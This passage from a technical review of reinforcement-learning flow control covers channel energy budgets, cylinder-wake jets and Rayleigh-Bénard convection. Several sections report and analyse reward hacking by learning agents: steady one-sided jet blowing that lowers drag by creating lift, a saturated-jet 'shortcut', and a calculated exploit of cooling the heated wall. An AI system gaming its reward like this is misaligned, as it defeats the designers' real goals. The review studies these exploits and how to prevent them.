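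Viscous forces do no work at the walls, because no-slip keeps the velocity components along the wall at zero and continuity then requires ∂v/∂y to be zero there too. Pressure usually accounts for most of the wall power. In one controller that Cavallazzi and colleagues examined, the kinetic-energy part was only 4% of the total.

Zero net mass flux also makes the wall power P_wall independent of the reference pressure, which is arbitrary because incompressible flow determines the pressure only up to a constant. Adding a constant p₀ everywhere changes P_wall by p₀∫v_w dA, which is zero if blowing and suction balance. Otherwise, P_wall and any reward that included it would depend on the choice of p₀.

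Let a subscript 0 mark the uncontrolled flow at the same flow rate. Drag reduction is then

DR = 1 − G/G₀,

and net energy saving is

NES = 1 − (P_pump + P_wall)/P₀ = DR − P_wall/P₀.

Since the flow rate is the same in both cases, DR is also the fractional fall in pumping power. It equals the fractional fall in average wall friction too, because under the no-slip condition, fluid passing through the wall carries no momentum along the channel.

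In the earlier invented example, policy A cut pumping from 100 units to 75 but used 30 on actuation. By these formulas, its drag reduction is 25% and its net energy saving is −5%. For policy B, the figures are 15% and 10%.

Speyer and Kim's figures show the same reversal in a less extreme form. The values below are fractions of the power for the uncontrolled turbulent flow, and the wall power is the total minus the pumping power.

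| Control | Pumping | Wall | Total | DR | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition control | 0.70 | about 0 | 0.70 | 30% | 30% |
| Wave, a = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 30% | 24% |
| Wave, a = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 70% | 19% |

The stronger wave has by far the largest drag reduction and the smallest net saving. It saves power relative to turbulence, but more power enters through the walls than through the pump. Speyer and Kim report this and add that friction in real actuators, which their calculation ignores, would make the strong wave look worse. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, drag reduction and net energy saving are a hackable pair on any set of policies that includes opposition control and this wave.

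Wall power can be negative in places, because high-pressure fluid leaving through a suction hole does work on the actuator. If half the wall takes 6 units from the actuators and the other half returns 4, the budget above counts a net 2. *Explainable deep reinforcement learning* counts only the positive contributions, so its total would be 6. This is safer when the hardware cannot recover the returned energy.

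### Why total power cannot fall below the laminar level

In 2009, Bewley and, independently, Fukagata, Sugiyama and Kasagi proved that blowing and suction at the walls of a straight channel can't reduce the total power needed to drive the flow below the laminar level, even if they reduce drag below it. *Controlling the onset of turbulence by streamwise traveling waves. Part 2* (2010) summarizes the result: the power exerted at the walls always exceeds the power saved by reducing drag below the laminar level. The proof takes only a few lines once the energy budget is written out.

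Place y = 0 at the centreline, so that the walls are at y = ±h. The laminar profile with mean velocity U_b is

U_L(y) = (3/2) U_b (1 − y²/h²).

Write the controlled velocity as u = U_L e_x + u′, where u′ now means everything that differs from the laminar profile, whether steady or fluctuating. Squaring the gradient splits the dissipation into

D = D_L + μ∫|∇u′|² dV + 2μ∫(dU_L/dy)(∂u′/∂y) dV,

where D_L is the laminar dissipation and the u′ in the last integral is the component of the remainder along the channel. Only that last integral, the cross term, could be negative. Integrating it by parts in y gives

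2μ ∫∫ [(dU_L/dy) u′] dx dz − 2μ (d²U_L/dy²) ∫ u′ dV,

with the square bracket evaluated at the upper wall minus the lower wall. The bracket is zero because both flows satisfy no-slip, so u′ vanishes at the walls. The volume integral is zero because both flows have the same flow rate. (The second derivative of a parabola is constant, which is why it can stand outside the integral.) The cross term therefore vanishes, and

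P_pump + P_wall = D_L + μ∫|∇u′|² dV ≥ D_L.

An uncontrolled laminar flow uses no wall power, so its pumping power equals D_L. Any departure from the laminar profile raises the total power required, however the blowing and suction vary in space and time.

A numerical example illustrates the cancellation. With h, U_b and μ set to 1, and dissipation measured as the integral of (dU/dy)² from −1 to 1, the laminar profile gives 6. The flatter profile U = 1.25(1 − y⁴), which has the same mean and is also zero at the walls, gives 50/7, or about 7.14. The difference between the profiles has a dissipation of 8/7. Since 6 + 8/7 = 50/7, the cross term is zero.

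The result does not hold if the assumptions are relaxed. If the flow rate can change, a controller can cut the dissipation from 6 to 1.5 by halving the velocity everywhere, which also halves the amount of fluid transported. If the fluid can slip freely along the walls, it can move as a solid plug with U = 1 and no dissipation. The cross term is then −12, which cancels the 6 from the laminar flow and the 6 from the remainder.

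The energy budget equates dissipation with the power supplied. This step uses the condition of zero net mass flux, which makes the wall power independent of the reference pressure. The inequality D ≥ D_L itself does not depend on that condition.

The bound still allows controllers to save a lot of power by suppressing turbulence. In the channel of Hasegawa and colleagues, laminar flow would need about 24% of the turbulent power, so the bound permits a net saving of up to 76% relative to the uncontrolled flow. The strong upstream wave has a total power of 0.81, roughly double its own laminar minimum of around 0.4.

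The choice of baseline therefore matters as much as the choice of measure. *Controlling the onset of turbulence by streamwise traveling waves. Part 1* (2010) calculates the net efficiency of travelling waves against both baselines and finds it negative whenever the flow would have stayed laminar without control. A net gain is possible only if the flow would have become turbulent without control, for instance when the wave keeps it laminar using little enough energy.

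Floryan extends the bound to flows driven by moving walls, and to control by sideways wall motion alone. Combining sideways wall motion with blowing and suction adds a term that can be negative. Let w be the sideways wall velocity and s the speed at which fluid leaves through the wall, negative where the wall blows. Total power is below the laminar level if, on average over time,

ρ∫w²s dA > μ∫|∇u′|² dV.

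The wall has to move sideways faster where it sucks than where it blows. This isn't enough, because the control also creates extra dissipation, which the designer can't know in advance. The criterion also assumes that the actuators recover all the work the fluid does on them. Floryan knew of no active control that had achieved such a saving. Grooved channels had achieved sub-laminar drag passively, and Fukagata, Sugiyama and Kasagi had suggested that blowing and suction might also beat the bound in a duct whose cross-section varies. The result therefore also assumes a straight channel.

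### Flow rate, pressure gradient or total power

A simulation of a channel has to hold something fixed while the control acts. Most studies fix the flow rate, but Hasegawa and colleagues show that fixing the pressure gradient or the total power changes the meaning of a successful control:

| Held fixed | Effect of a successful control | Pumping power |
|---|---|---|
| Flow rate | Lower pressure gradient | Falls |
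| Pressure gradient | Higher flow rate | Rises |
| Total power | Higher flow rate | Falls by the power given to the control |

With a fixed pressure gradient, drag reduction is impossible because the average wall friction must balance a constant driving force. A reward for lower average friction would give the learning algorithm nothing to improve, so a designer would have to reward flow rate instead. An upstream wave could then earn a high reward by pumping, without a penalty for the power it uses at the wall.

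Conclusions about the physics can also change with whether the simulation fixes the flow rate or the pressure gradient, and with how the researcher scales the velocities. Hasegawa and colleagues compare simulations of an oscillating wall, which slides back and forth across the flow to disturb the near-wall vortices. Depending on these choices, the same technique appears either to suppress turbulent fluctuations strongly or to leave their intensity almost unchanged.

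Fixing the total power brings the cost of control into the simulation itself. At each time step, the code subtracts the current control power from the total and divides the remainder by the flow rate to set the pressure gradient. A controller that uses more power leaves less for the pump. The energy bound then becomes a speed limit. Laminar flow dissipates 3μU_b²/h per unit of wall area, so a total power P per unit area can't produce a mean velocity above

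U_max = √(Ph/3μ).

Let γ be the share of the power that goes to the control, and let U be the mean velocity divided by U_max. Hasegawa and colleagues derive

U² + TU = 1 − γ,

where T measures the contribution of turbulence through the same weighted integral of ⟨−u′v′⟩ as in the friction identity. Their uncontrolled flow has U ≈ 0.49, which gives T ≈ 1.56. A control that takes 10% of the power must therefore reduce T by about 13% just to restore the original flow rate. One that takes 25% must reduce it by about 33%.

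The oscillating wall narrowly passes the less demanding test, with its best result, a flow rate increase of about 3%, at γ ≈ 0.1. Above γ = 0.25 there was no gain, although in a simulation with a fixed flow rate the drag reduction would have kept growing with stronger forcing. The result is consistent with earlier work at a fixed flow rate, for which *Controlling the onset of turbulence by streamwise traveling waves. Part 2* gives a maximum net power gain of 7.3%. The percentages differ because the power needed to pump a turbulent flow increases almost with the cube of its speed.

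Setting γ = 1, so that the pump receives no power, again distinguishes the two kinds of control. The oscillating wall then produces no flow along the channel, while a travelling wave of the kind Min and colleagues used can still drive one. Fixing the total power allows that kind of pumping but includes the power it delivers to the fluid in the total. Losses inside the actuators are left out unless the designer adds them.

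## Cylinder wakes from 2019: balanced jets and the sideways-force loophole

Much of the early work on flow control by reinforcement learning studied the wake of a cylinder. A cylinder is a bluff body: the stream separates from its surface and leaves a wide, slow wake. Above a certain speed the wake becomes unsteady, and the layers of fluid leaving the upper and lower sides alternately roll up into vortices. Each vortex lowers the pressure on its own side as it forms, so the lift swings from one side to the other once per shedding cycle, while the drag rises and falls twice.

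The Reynolds number, Re = ŪD/ν, measures inertia relative to viscosity, where Ū is the mean speed of the incoming flow, D the diameter and ν the kinematic viscosity. Rabault and colleagues worked at Re = 100, in a two-dimensional channel 22 diameters long and 4.1 high. Their uncontrolled cylinder had a mean drag coefficient of 3.205. To find how much of this drag came from shedding, they also simulated only the upper half of the channel, with a symmetry condition that prevents alternate shedding. The whole cylinder's drag coefficient was then 2.93, so shedding accounts for 0.275, or 8.6% of the total.

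Rabault and colleagues' trained controller lowered the drag coefficient by 8%, to about 2.95, which removed about 93% of the drag caused by vortex shedding. The jets were strongest at the start, peaking at 2% of the flow that meets the cylinder, a third of what the code allowed. After about three shedding cycles, a peak of 0.6% was enough to maintain the calmer wake. When the researchers switched the jets off, the original shedding soon returned.

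### What the balance excludes

The two jets sit at the top and bottom of the cylinder and blow at right angles to its surface, so neither pushes fluid directly backwards. Without the condition Q₁ + Q₂ = 0, the agent could still try to reduce drag by blowing or sucking through both jets at once. Blowing would add fluid to the low-pressure region behind the cylinder, and sucking would remove the slow fluid near the surface.

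Balancing the jets also prevents a large pressure surge in the simulation, because it keeps the total flow downstream constant. Any net injection would make all the fluid between the cylinder and the outlet speed up together. Suppose both jets go from rest towards blowing at their 6% limit. The code moves each jet a tenth of the way to its new setting in every solver step of 0.005 time units. By a rough estimate, the fluid downstream would have to accelerate at 0.86 Ū²/D during the first step. Over the 20 diameters to the outlet, this takes a pressure difference of about 17ρŪ², more than thirty times the stream's dynamic pressure, ½ρŪ².

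### Blowing to one side

Rabault and Kuhnle (2019), in *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning Strategies of Flow Control through a Multi-environment Approach*, kept the cylinder and the balanced jets but used 151 pressure probes. Their main aim was to shorten training by running up to 60 simulations in parallel. In an appendix, they compare training with and without a penalty on lift. Without the penalty, the agent learned a strategy they call "cheating". From some point on, one jet blew and the other sucked, both at full strength, and neither ever reversed. The two flow rates still added up to zero at every instant, but the wake bent to one side, the drag fell and the cylinder acquired a large steady lift.

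In earlier experiments by Rabault and colleagues without a lift penalty, the agent reduced drag by up to about 18%, depending on the configuration. The same reduction from the uncontrolled drag coefficient of 3.205 would give about 2.63. This is far below the 2.93 of the flow without vortex shedding, so even perfect suppression of the vortices could not have produced it. A designer can therefore simulate the flow without shedding and treat drag below that value as a warning, though a controller can still exploit the reward without going below it.

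For two directly opposed jets, the constraint Q₁ + Q₂ = 0 also cancels the momentum that the jets exchange with the fluid. The upper jet adds upward momentum by blowing, and the lower one removes the same amount by sucking fluid upwards into the cylinder. The lift comes from pressure changes on the cylinder's surface as the jets alter the flow around it, and the constraint does not limit these changes.

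The constraint is also looser than its usual name suggests. Rabault and Kuhnle call their actuators synthetic jets. A real synthetic jet draws fluid in and expels it through the same opening, so its flow averages to zero over each cycle. In the simulation, the two jets' flows only have to cancel each other. One jet can therefore blow steadily while the other sucks, as if a duct carried fluid through the cylinder. Requiring each jet's own flow to average to zero over time would have ruled this out.

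### What the lift penalty changes

Rabault and Kuhnle instead put the lift into the reward. With drag counted as positive, it is

r = −⟨D⟩ − |⟨L⟩|,

where D and L are the drag and lift forces and the angle brackets denote an average over one action. Rabault and colleagues had given lift a weight of 0.2. Since both coefficients divide the force by the same quantity, the weight of 1 here is five times as strict.

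The stabilised wake has a drag coefficient of 2.95 and roughly no mean lift, while a biased flow has a drag coefficient of 2.63. With a lift penalty weight of 0.2, the penalty outweighs this 0.32 reduction in drag only if the biased flow's mean lift coefficient exceeds 1.6. With a weight of 1, the threshold is 0.32.

The length of the averaging window affects which behaviour the penalty discourages. In the uncontrolled flow at Re = 100, the lift coefficient swings between about −1 and 1. Rabault and colleagues averaged it over a full shedding cycle, which almost cancels these swings, so their penalty acts mainly on a steady bias. Rabault and Kuhnle averaged over about a tenth of a cycle before taking the absolute value. If the swings are sinusoidal, their penalty for the uncontrolled flow averages about 0.63 in units of the coefficient, so the agent can earn reward by reducing the oscillation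 as well as by avoiding a bias.

Later work mostly returned to the smaller weight. *Comparative analysis of machine learning methods for active flow control* (Pino, Schena and colleagues, 2022) used it with the four-jet cylinder of Tang and colleagues. *Active Flow Control for Bluff Body Drag Reduction Using Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used it for comparison with a new reward on a square body.

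| Source | Body | Re | Weight on lift | Averaging window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabault and colleagues | Cylinder, two jets | 100 | 0.2 | One shedding cycle |
| Rabault and Kuhnle | Cylinder, two jets | 100 | 1 | One action, about a tenth of a cycle |
| Pino and colleagues | Cylinder, four jets | 400 | 0.2 | A few hundredths of a cycle at most |
| Xia and colleagues | Square, two jets | 100 | 0.2 | One action |

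Pino and colleagues subtract the mean of the four raw flow rates from each, so the jets add no net fluid. Their lift penalty is also meant to stop controllers from "simply blocking the incoming flow". But the simulation fixes how much fluid enters at the inlet, so the jets can't hold the stream back and can only divert it around the cylinder.

Pino and colleagues compared four learning methods. Genetic programming, which evolves the formula linking the sensors to the jets, was the most successful and reduced average drag by 33%. Two others adjusted the 20 weights of a linear rule that turned five pressure readings into four flow rates. These linear controllers ended with constant, unequal flow rates once the shedding had weakened. None of the four methods found a symmetric policy. Pino and colleagues think this is probably because the episode lasted fewer than three shedding cycles.

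The 2019 exploit also used constant unequal blowing. It needn't be an exploit here, because the reward already penalized lift. But neither the subtracted mean nor the penalty rules it out if it reduces drag by more than a fifth of the lift it creates. The reward also did little to favor one strategy over another. The two linear methods had almost the same average reward, 6.53 and 6.41, with very different weights.

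### Paying for the jets in units of power

Xia and colleagues avoid having to guess a weight on lift by writing the reward as a difference between two powers:

r = (F₀ − F) U∞ − Σ ρ|Uⱼ|³S.

Here F₀ is the average drag force without control, F is the drag force averaged over one action, U∞ is the speed of the stream, Uⱼ is the mean velocity of jet j, and S is the area of its opening. The first term is the power saved by reducing drag, and the second is the power spent on the jets. The formula applies the idea of net energy saving to a body in a stream.

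The cube makes strong jets disproportionately expensive. Xia and colleagues tested a square body at Re = 100, with a jet near the rear edge of its top and bottom surfaces. The jets had to balance, and neither could exceed a flow rate of 0.1, in units of the stream's speed times the height of the body. The uncontrolled drag coefficient was about 1.45, which corresponds to a drag power of 0.725. From these figures, the cost of running both jets steadily is:

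| Flow rate of each jet | Power charged for both | Share of uncontrolled drag power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the limit) | 0.2 | 28% |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 3.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.03% |

Blowing to one side at full strength would therefore have to cut drag by 28% to avoid lowering the reward. At half strength, a 3.4% cut would be enough. The reward contains no term for lift, so it heavily penalizes the most extreme version of the exploit but barely penalizes a gentle bias. Whether a gentle bias raises the reward depends on the flow around the particular body.

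The problem did not arise in the trained controller with the best sensors. With 64 pressure sensors in the wake, it suppressed the shedding completely and its jets faded to zero, because the unstable steady flow needs hardly any effort to maintain once reached. A body that is symmetric from top to bottom has no mean lift in a steady symmetric flow, so this policy also avoids the harm that the reward leaves out. A flow that needed constant strong forcing would give the agent more reason to accept one undesirable effect to reduce another.

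Whether the agent could find that policy depended on its sensors. With 64 sensors on the rear face of the body and only current readings, the reward for an episode was 21.87, compared with 37.72 with sensors in the wake, and the drag reduction was about half as large. Giving the network the last 27 sets of pressure readings and jet settings raised the reward to 34.35. The incentive was the same in each case, and the low score came from missing information about the wake.

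The formula has no tuned weight, but it still depends on modelling choices. For the parabolic jet profile in this simulation, kinetic energy flows through an opening at about 0.77ρ|Uⱼ|³S, so the formula overstates this flow by about 30%. It omits losses inside a real actuator and the work done against pressure at the opening, which can matter more. It counts both suction and blowing as energy use, and doesn't subtract energy the fluid returns. A designer concerned with the electricity bill would need to measure how much power the actual hardware uses.

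### The shortcut at Reynolds number 400

A lift penalty did not prevent the exploit from reappearing in 2026. Jia and Xu (2026), in *Toward Fully Stabilized Flow Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a pair of balanced jets at five positions on a cylinder, from 60° to 120°, and at Reynolds numbers from 100 to 400. Their first reward was

r = C_D0 − C_D − ω|C_L|,

where C_D0 is the uncontrolled drag coefficient and ω the weight on lift. At Re = 100, every position gave a drag reduction of 8% and almost no remaining lift oscillation. At Re = 400, the results depended heavily on where the jets were.

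With the jets at 105° and Re = 400, they compared four ways of training:

| Reward | What the agent observed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Current readings | Drag and lift kept oscillating |
| Original, with retuned learning settings | Current readings | Jets at their limits, much lower drag, maximum lift |
| New | Current readings | Drag and lift kept oscillating |
| New | Readings over time | Steady flow, low drag, little lift |

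Jia and Xu call the second result a "shortcut". The learning curve was smooth and stable, so the run would have looked successful to someone watching only the reward.

The first two runs used the same reward. The retuning changed only the learning algorithm, including how much it explores and how far it may change the policy in one update. The reward was therefore exploitable in both runs, but only one exploited it. A clean result from one training run is thus weak evidence that the next will be clean. At Re = 200, the same retuning produced no shortcut.

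Jia and Xu treat the shortcut as a sign that the reward does not match the intended outcome. That reading fits if the saturated jets earned more reward than a steady wake would have, which would mean ω was too small. If they earned less, the agent had settled on a strategy that was poor even by its own reward, and a better search might have been enough.

The new reward is

r = C_D0 − C̄_D − ω₁|C̄_L| − ω₂(σ_D + σ_L),

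where the bars denote sliding averages and σ_D and σ_L are the standard deviations of the drag and lift coefficients over a shedding period. Jia and Xu also gave more weight to the goals of a stable wake and low lift. The two penalties do different work. A constant sideways force has a standard deviation of zero, so the σ terms would not detect steady biased blowing at all. Only the term in ω₁ counts against it. The σ terms deal with oscillation, which an average over a full cycle can hide.

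Lift oscillation was a problem in the first round of tests. At Re = 400, jets at 75° reduced drag by 37%, the most of the five positions. Their mean lift coefficient was 0.05, but its standard deviation was 1.07. Jets at 105° reduced drag by 33%, and the standard deviation of their lift coefficient was 0.36. Jia and Xu describe the 75° result as sacrificing stable lift for lower drag. A penalty on cycle-averaged lift, like the original one from 2018, would have been small despite this oscillation.

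The third row of the table shows that changing the reward was not enough. The agent in that test received pressure readings from a single moment, and similar readings can come from wakes that are about to develop differently. In the successful version, the agent received a series of readings over time. Jia and Xu justify this with Takens' embedding theorem, under which the history of a few measurements can, under suitable conditions, reconstruct the state of a larger system. Xia and colleagues had used the same argument for their square body.

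With both changes, the best controllers reduced drag by 28% at Re = 300 and 34% at Re = 400, and suppressed 99% of the lift. The oscillating flows at 75° had larger drag reductions, 31% and 37%, so a comparison by drag reduction alone would rank the repaired controllers lower.

The new reward still has no term for jet power. Most of the repaired controllers used little power because a stabilised wake needs only small corrections, but the pair of jets at 60° kept blowing steadily even late in the run. Jia and Xu recommend adding constraints that limit extreme actions. A tighter limit would reduce the force a biased policy could apply, but the policy could still hold its jets at the new limit.

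### A real stream with rotating cylinders

In a laboratory, numerical errors cannot add energy to the flow, and the fluid conserves mass without a constraint in the code. Fan and colleagues trained an agent in a laboratory experiment in 2020, which Xia and colleagues summarise. The experiment ran at a Reynolds number of the order of 10⁵, about a thousand times that of the first simulated cylinder wakes. The agent controlled drag by setting the rotation speeds of two cylinders downstream of a bluff body.

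A rotating cylinder drags fluid with its surface but adds none, so it needs no rule to balance mass flow. The agent found the same open-loop strategy (one that doesn't use sensor readings) that a laborious grid search had already identified as the best. Detailed simulations then supported the experimental results.

The agreement is good evidence that the agent searched well and that its result did not come from a simulator fault. It is weaker evidence that the objective was well chosen, because two searches that omit the same penalty can reach the same wasteful answer. A reward based only on measured drag would ignore the motors' power use and any sideways force from cylinders spinning at unequal speeds.

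## Heat convection from 2020: holding the mean wall temperature fixed

A controller that acts on heat can cheat more simply than one that acts through a pair of jets, because it can turn the heating down. The standard test case is Rayleigh-Bénard convection, the motion of a layer of fluid between a hot plate below and a cold plate above. Warm fluid near the bottom is lighter than the fluid above it and tends to rise, while viscosity and conduction oppose this motion. If buoyancy is too weak to overcome them, the fluid stays still and heat crosses the layer by conduction alone. Otherwise, warm plumes rise, cold ones sink, and the fluid settles into rolls that turn in opposite directions. Two neighbouring rolls make up a convection cell.

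The Rayleigh number measures the strength of the buoyancy:

Ra = gα(T_H − T_C)H³/(νκ).

Here g is gravitational acceleration, α is the fluid's thermal expansion coefficient, and T_H and T_C are the temperatures of the hot and cold plates. H is the depth of the layer, ν is the kinematic viscosity, and κ is the thermal diffusivity, which determines how fast heat spreads by conduction. In a wide layer between solid plates, convection starts at Ra = 1,708. The Nusselt number, Nu, is the total heat transfer divided by what conduction alone would carry, so a motionless layer has Nu = 1.

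Beintema, Corbetta and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Rayleigh-Bénard convection via Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to train a learning agent on this problem. One of their examples is silicon crystal growth, where a larger temperature gradient speeds up the process but also sets the fluid moving, which damages the crystal. The engineer therefore wants to keep the fluid calm at the full temperature difference. The agent can vary the temperature along the hot wall, and its reward is −Nu.

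### Turning down the heat

In a layer with Ra = 10,000, a cold wall at temperature 1 and a hot wall at 2, convection stops once the temperature difference between the walls falls below 1,708/10,000, or about 0.17, because Ra is proportional to that difference. A policy that set every heater to just under 1.17 would stop the convection without sensors or any control of the flow. It would also remove 83% of the temperature difference that the crystal grower wanted to keep.

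This degenerate solution's score depends on how Nu is defined. Beintema and colleagues divide the heat flow by the heat that conduction would carry at the nominal temperature difference of 1. This would give the cooled layer Nu = 0.17, compared with 2.09 for the uncontrolled flow in their box and 1 for perfect control. Using conduction at the actual temperature difference instead would give 1, the same as for perfect control. Some later papers count only the heat carried by the moving fluid, which would give 0, the best possible value. Under all three definitions, the cooled layer scores at least as well as a calm layer at the nominal temperature difference.

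Limiting each heater's temperature range does not solve the problem. Beintema and colleagues let a heater's temperature differ from 2 by at most 0.75, so with this limit alone an agent could cool the whole wall to 1.25. Ra would then be 2,500, and some weak convection may remain. Their uncontrolled Nusselt number at Ra = 3,000 is 1.14, so the heat flow at 2,500 should be at most about 0.25 × 1.14 = 0.29 in nominal units, 86% below the original 2.09.

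Controlling convection at a fixed mean wall temperature gets harder at higher Rayleigh numbers, but cooling the wall still works. At Ra = 10⁶ the uncontrolled Nusselt number is 6.1, and the learned controllers of Beintema and colleagues lower it by about 2.5. Cooling the wall to 1.25 would reduce Ra to 250,000 and the heat flow to less than 1.2. An agent that could use either method would have a strong incentive to cool the wall.

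### What the fixed mean guarantees

The remedy is to let the heaters vary but hold their average at T_H. To see what this does to the reward, write the Nusselt number at one moment as an average over the whole box:

Nu(t) = (T̄ − T_C)/(T_H − T_C) + H⟨u_y T⟩/[κ(T_H − T_C)],

where T̄ is the current mean temperature of the bottom wall, u_y the vertical velocity, T the fluid's temperature and the angle brackets an average over the box. The first term is conduction. It depends only on the walls' mean temperatures, because averaging a vertical gradient over the depth leaves the difference between bottom and top. With T̄ held at T_H, this term equals 1 however the heat is spread along the wall. The controller can then improve its score only through the second term, the heat that the fluid carries as it moves.

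That term has a floor. Taking the dot product of the equation of motion with the velocity and averaging over the box and a long time, as for the channel's energy budget, gives

αg⟨u_y T⟩ = ν⟨|∇u|²⟩.

The left side is the power that buoyancy supplies per unit mass, and the right side is the rate at which viscosity dissipates it. The plates supply no power because they don't move and no fluid passes through them. Dissipation cannot be negative, so the long-run Nusselt number cannot fall below 1, and it equals 1 only if the fluid is still. A single reading can dip below 1, but no policy can keep it there. Fixing the mean wall temperature therefore closes the loophole completely, and the best attainable score is now that of a motionless layer at the full mean temperature difference.

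Beintema and colleagues say that the rule keeps the Rayleigh number well defined. Vignon, Rabault and colleagues (2023), in *Effective control of two-dimensional Rayleigh-Bénard convection*, explain that changing the mean would alter the flow regime and with it the mechanism that drives the instability. These are the first two papers on the subject, and neither presents the rule as a defence against cheating. Both teams fixed the mean from the start, so their agents never had the chance to cool the wall, and the exploit here is calculated rather than observed.

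### Centring and rescaling the heaters

In the set-up of Vignon and colleagues, the policy proposes a raw action aⱼ between −1 and 1 for each of N heaters. The code then applies two formulas, written here in a slightly simplified but equivalent form:

T′ⱼ = aⱼ − (1/N) Σ aᵢ

Tⱼ = C T′ⱼ / max(1, maxᵢ|T′ᵢ|), with C = 0.75.

The first is the same mean subtraction as for the jets on a cylinder. The second converts the result into a temperature change and shrinks all the heaters by a common factor if any of them would exceed the limit of 0.75. With four heaters and invented raw actions, the steps are:

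| | Heater 1 | Heater 2 | Heater 3 | Heater 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw action | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Mean subtracted | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Rescaled by 0.75/1.2 | 0.75 | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Wall temperature | 2.75 | 2.125 | 1.625 | 1.5 | 2 |

If a policy proposes −1 for all four heaters to try to cool the wall, the four values become zero after the first step, and the wall has a uniform temperature of 2.

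Clipping the values after centring would break the constraint, as it does for jets, and an agent could learn to exploit the error. The most effective way is to set one heater in four to 1 and the rest to −1. Centring turns these values into 1.5 and −0.5, clipping reduces the 1.5 to 1, and the wall's mean temperature drops to about 1.906. The Rayleigh number falls from 10,000 to about 9,060. This is far too small a drop to stop convection, but the change in wall temperature lowers the conduction term by 0.094 at every step, even if the agent hasn't learned to control the flow.

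Beintema and colleagues clip the proposed temperatures before centring and rescaling them, so the mean stays fixed. Each of the ten heaters has only two possible proposed values, +0.75 and −0.75, which gives 1,024 combinations. They count 1,023 distinct actions because "all hot" and "all cold" produce the same uniform wall.

Vignon and colleagues also smooth the temperature jumps between neighbouring heaters, using a cubic curve to blend the outer 10% of each segment into the next. If the blend is symmetric about the join, it raises one heater's average temperature by as much as it lowers the other's, so the mean wall temperature stays the same. An asymmetric blend would reintroduce a small error in the mean, as clipping does.

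*Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) later applies the same method to 12 heaters, keeping each between 1.25 and 2.75 and their mean at 2. The rule acts on the heater settings before any model of the fluid receives them, so it still holds when the agent trains on a surrogate (a learned approximation of the flow) instead of the full simulation.

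### A square box and a stacked pair of cells

Beintema and colleagues simulated a two-dimensional square box with insulated side walls. Their agent read the temperature and velocity at 64 points over the last four control steps and set ten heaters. For comparison, they tuned a linear controller, which cools the wall beneath rising fluid and heats it beneath sinking fluid, in proportion to the vertical velocity. Both controllers had to keep the same mean wall temperature and stay within the same limits.

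The linear controller kept the fluid essentially still up to Ra of about 10⁴, and the learned one up to about 3 × 10⁴. Beyond that, neither could stop the convection. The learned controller still lowered the Nusselt number by roughly 2.5 for Ra below 3 × 10⁶, and the linear one by about 1.5 for Ra below 10⁶. (The paper's abstract speaks of a reduction by a "factor" of about 2.5, but the results give a difference.)

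At Ra = 10⁵ the agent found a flow that Beintema and colleagues had not suggested to it, with two cells stacked one above the other. Heat can cross the interface between them only by conduction. Each cell spans half the depth and half the temperature difference. Ra is proportional to the temperature difference and to the cube of the depth, so each cell's Rayleigh number is (1/2) × (1/2)³ = 1/16 of the original, or 6,250. This fits reasonably well with the Nusselt numbers. Subtracting 2.5 from the uncontrolled Nu of 3.85 at Ra = 10⁵ gives 1.35, which lies between the uncontrolled values for the same box of 1.14 at Ra = 3,000 and 2.09 at Ra = 10,000.

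Cooling the wall would also have lowered the effective Rayleigh number, but the stacked cells leave the full temperature difference across the layer, so a crystal grower would still get the gradient. The stacked cells are unstable, and the agent has to act continuously to hold them in place. At Ra = 3 × 10⁶, it appeared to attempt the same arrangement and fail.

Beintema and colleagues suspect that the limit comes from the heaters. Reducing the number of measuring points from 64 to 4 hardly affected performance, but a change at the wall takes time to spread into the fluid. In a chaotic flow, small differences grow exponentially over a characteristic time, and if the delay approaches that time, the action arrives too late to be useful. They demonstrated the effect of a delay on the Lorenz system, a simplified three-variable model of convection, not on the full flow.

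### Merging cells

Vignon and colleagues argue that an agent controlling a narrow box can use the side walls to move convection cells around and break them up, a strategy that would not carry over to a wide industrial layer. They therefore simulated a layer π times as wide as it is deep, with periodic sides. Ten agents shared one policy, and each set one heater. Each agent was rewarded mainly for a low Nusselt number over the whole layer, with roughly 10% of the reward based on the column of fluid above its own heater.

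Without control, the flow settled into two cells with Nu = 2.68. The trained agents heated the wall under the sinking plumes and cooled it under the rising ones, as a linear controller would. This weakened both cells until they merged into one, and Nu fell to about 2.07. When Vignon and colleagues switched the control off and restored the uniform wall temperature, the single cell remained and Nu drifted down to 2.05, the lowest value they saw. They considered the heaters' continued activity after the merger to be noise.

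This result passes a strict test for degenerate solutions. The wall is uniform again at temperature 2, exactly as before the control started, but the layer still carries 23.5% less heat. The fluid has at least two stable patterns under identical conditions, and the controller moved it from one to the other, where it stays without further control.

It is less clear whether the same could happen in a much wider layer. The periodic sides force this box to hold a whole number of cells, so a cell can be 3.14, 1.57 or 1.05 times as wide as the layer is deep, but nothing in between. Near the onset of convection, cells in a wide layer tend to be about 2 times as wide as the layer is deep. The two-cell state may therefore be more cramped than the cells of an unconfined layer, and part of the benefit of merging may come from relieving that. A test would need a box long enough for many cells, where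 the controller would have to merge them in pairs and the wide cells would have to stay merged.

*Control of Rayleigh-Bénard Convection* (Markmann, Straat and colleagues, 2025) used the same periodic box with 12 heaters and a single agent. In its more turbulent flows, the uncontrolled fluid usually formed two cells but occasionally ended with one, and then carried less heat. The merged state therefore sometimes arises without control in that box, and part of the controller's achievement is reaching it reliably. The agent merged the cells, widened the remaining one as far as it could, and sometimes fell back to two. Returning to two cells hardly lowered the average reward, so nothing in the training discouraged it.

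Becktepe, Franz and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control*. Vignon and colleagues trained and tested their agents from the same saved flow, so the result does not show that the policy can merge cells from other starting states. Markmann and colleagues saved 35 different flows for each Rayleigh number and used separate ones for training and testing. Their agent merged cells from new starting states, which removes much of the doubt about the starting point, though the doubt about the length of the box remains.

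By 2026, merging had become a goal in itself. *Deep reinforcement learning with spatial and temporal awareness for active boundary control* (2026) uses learning agents specifically to induce it from the boundary.

### Three dimensions and stronger turbulence

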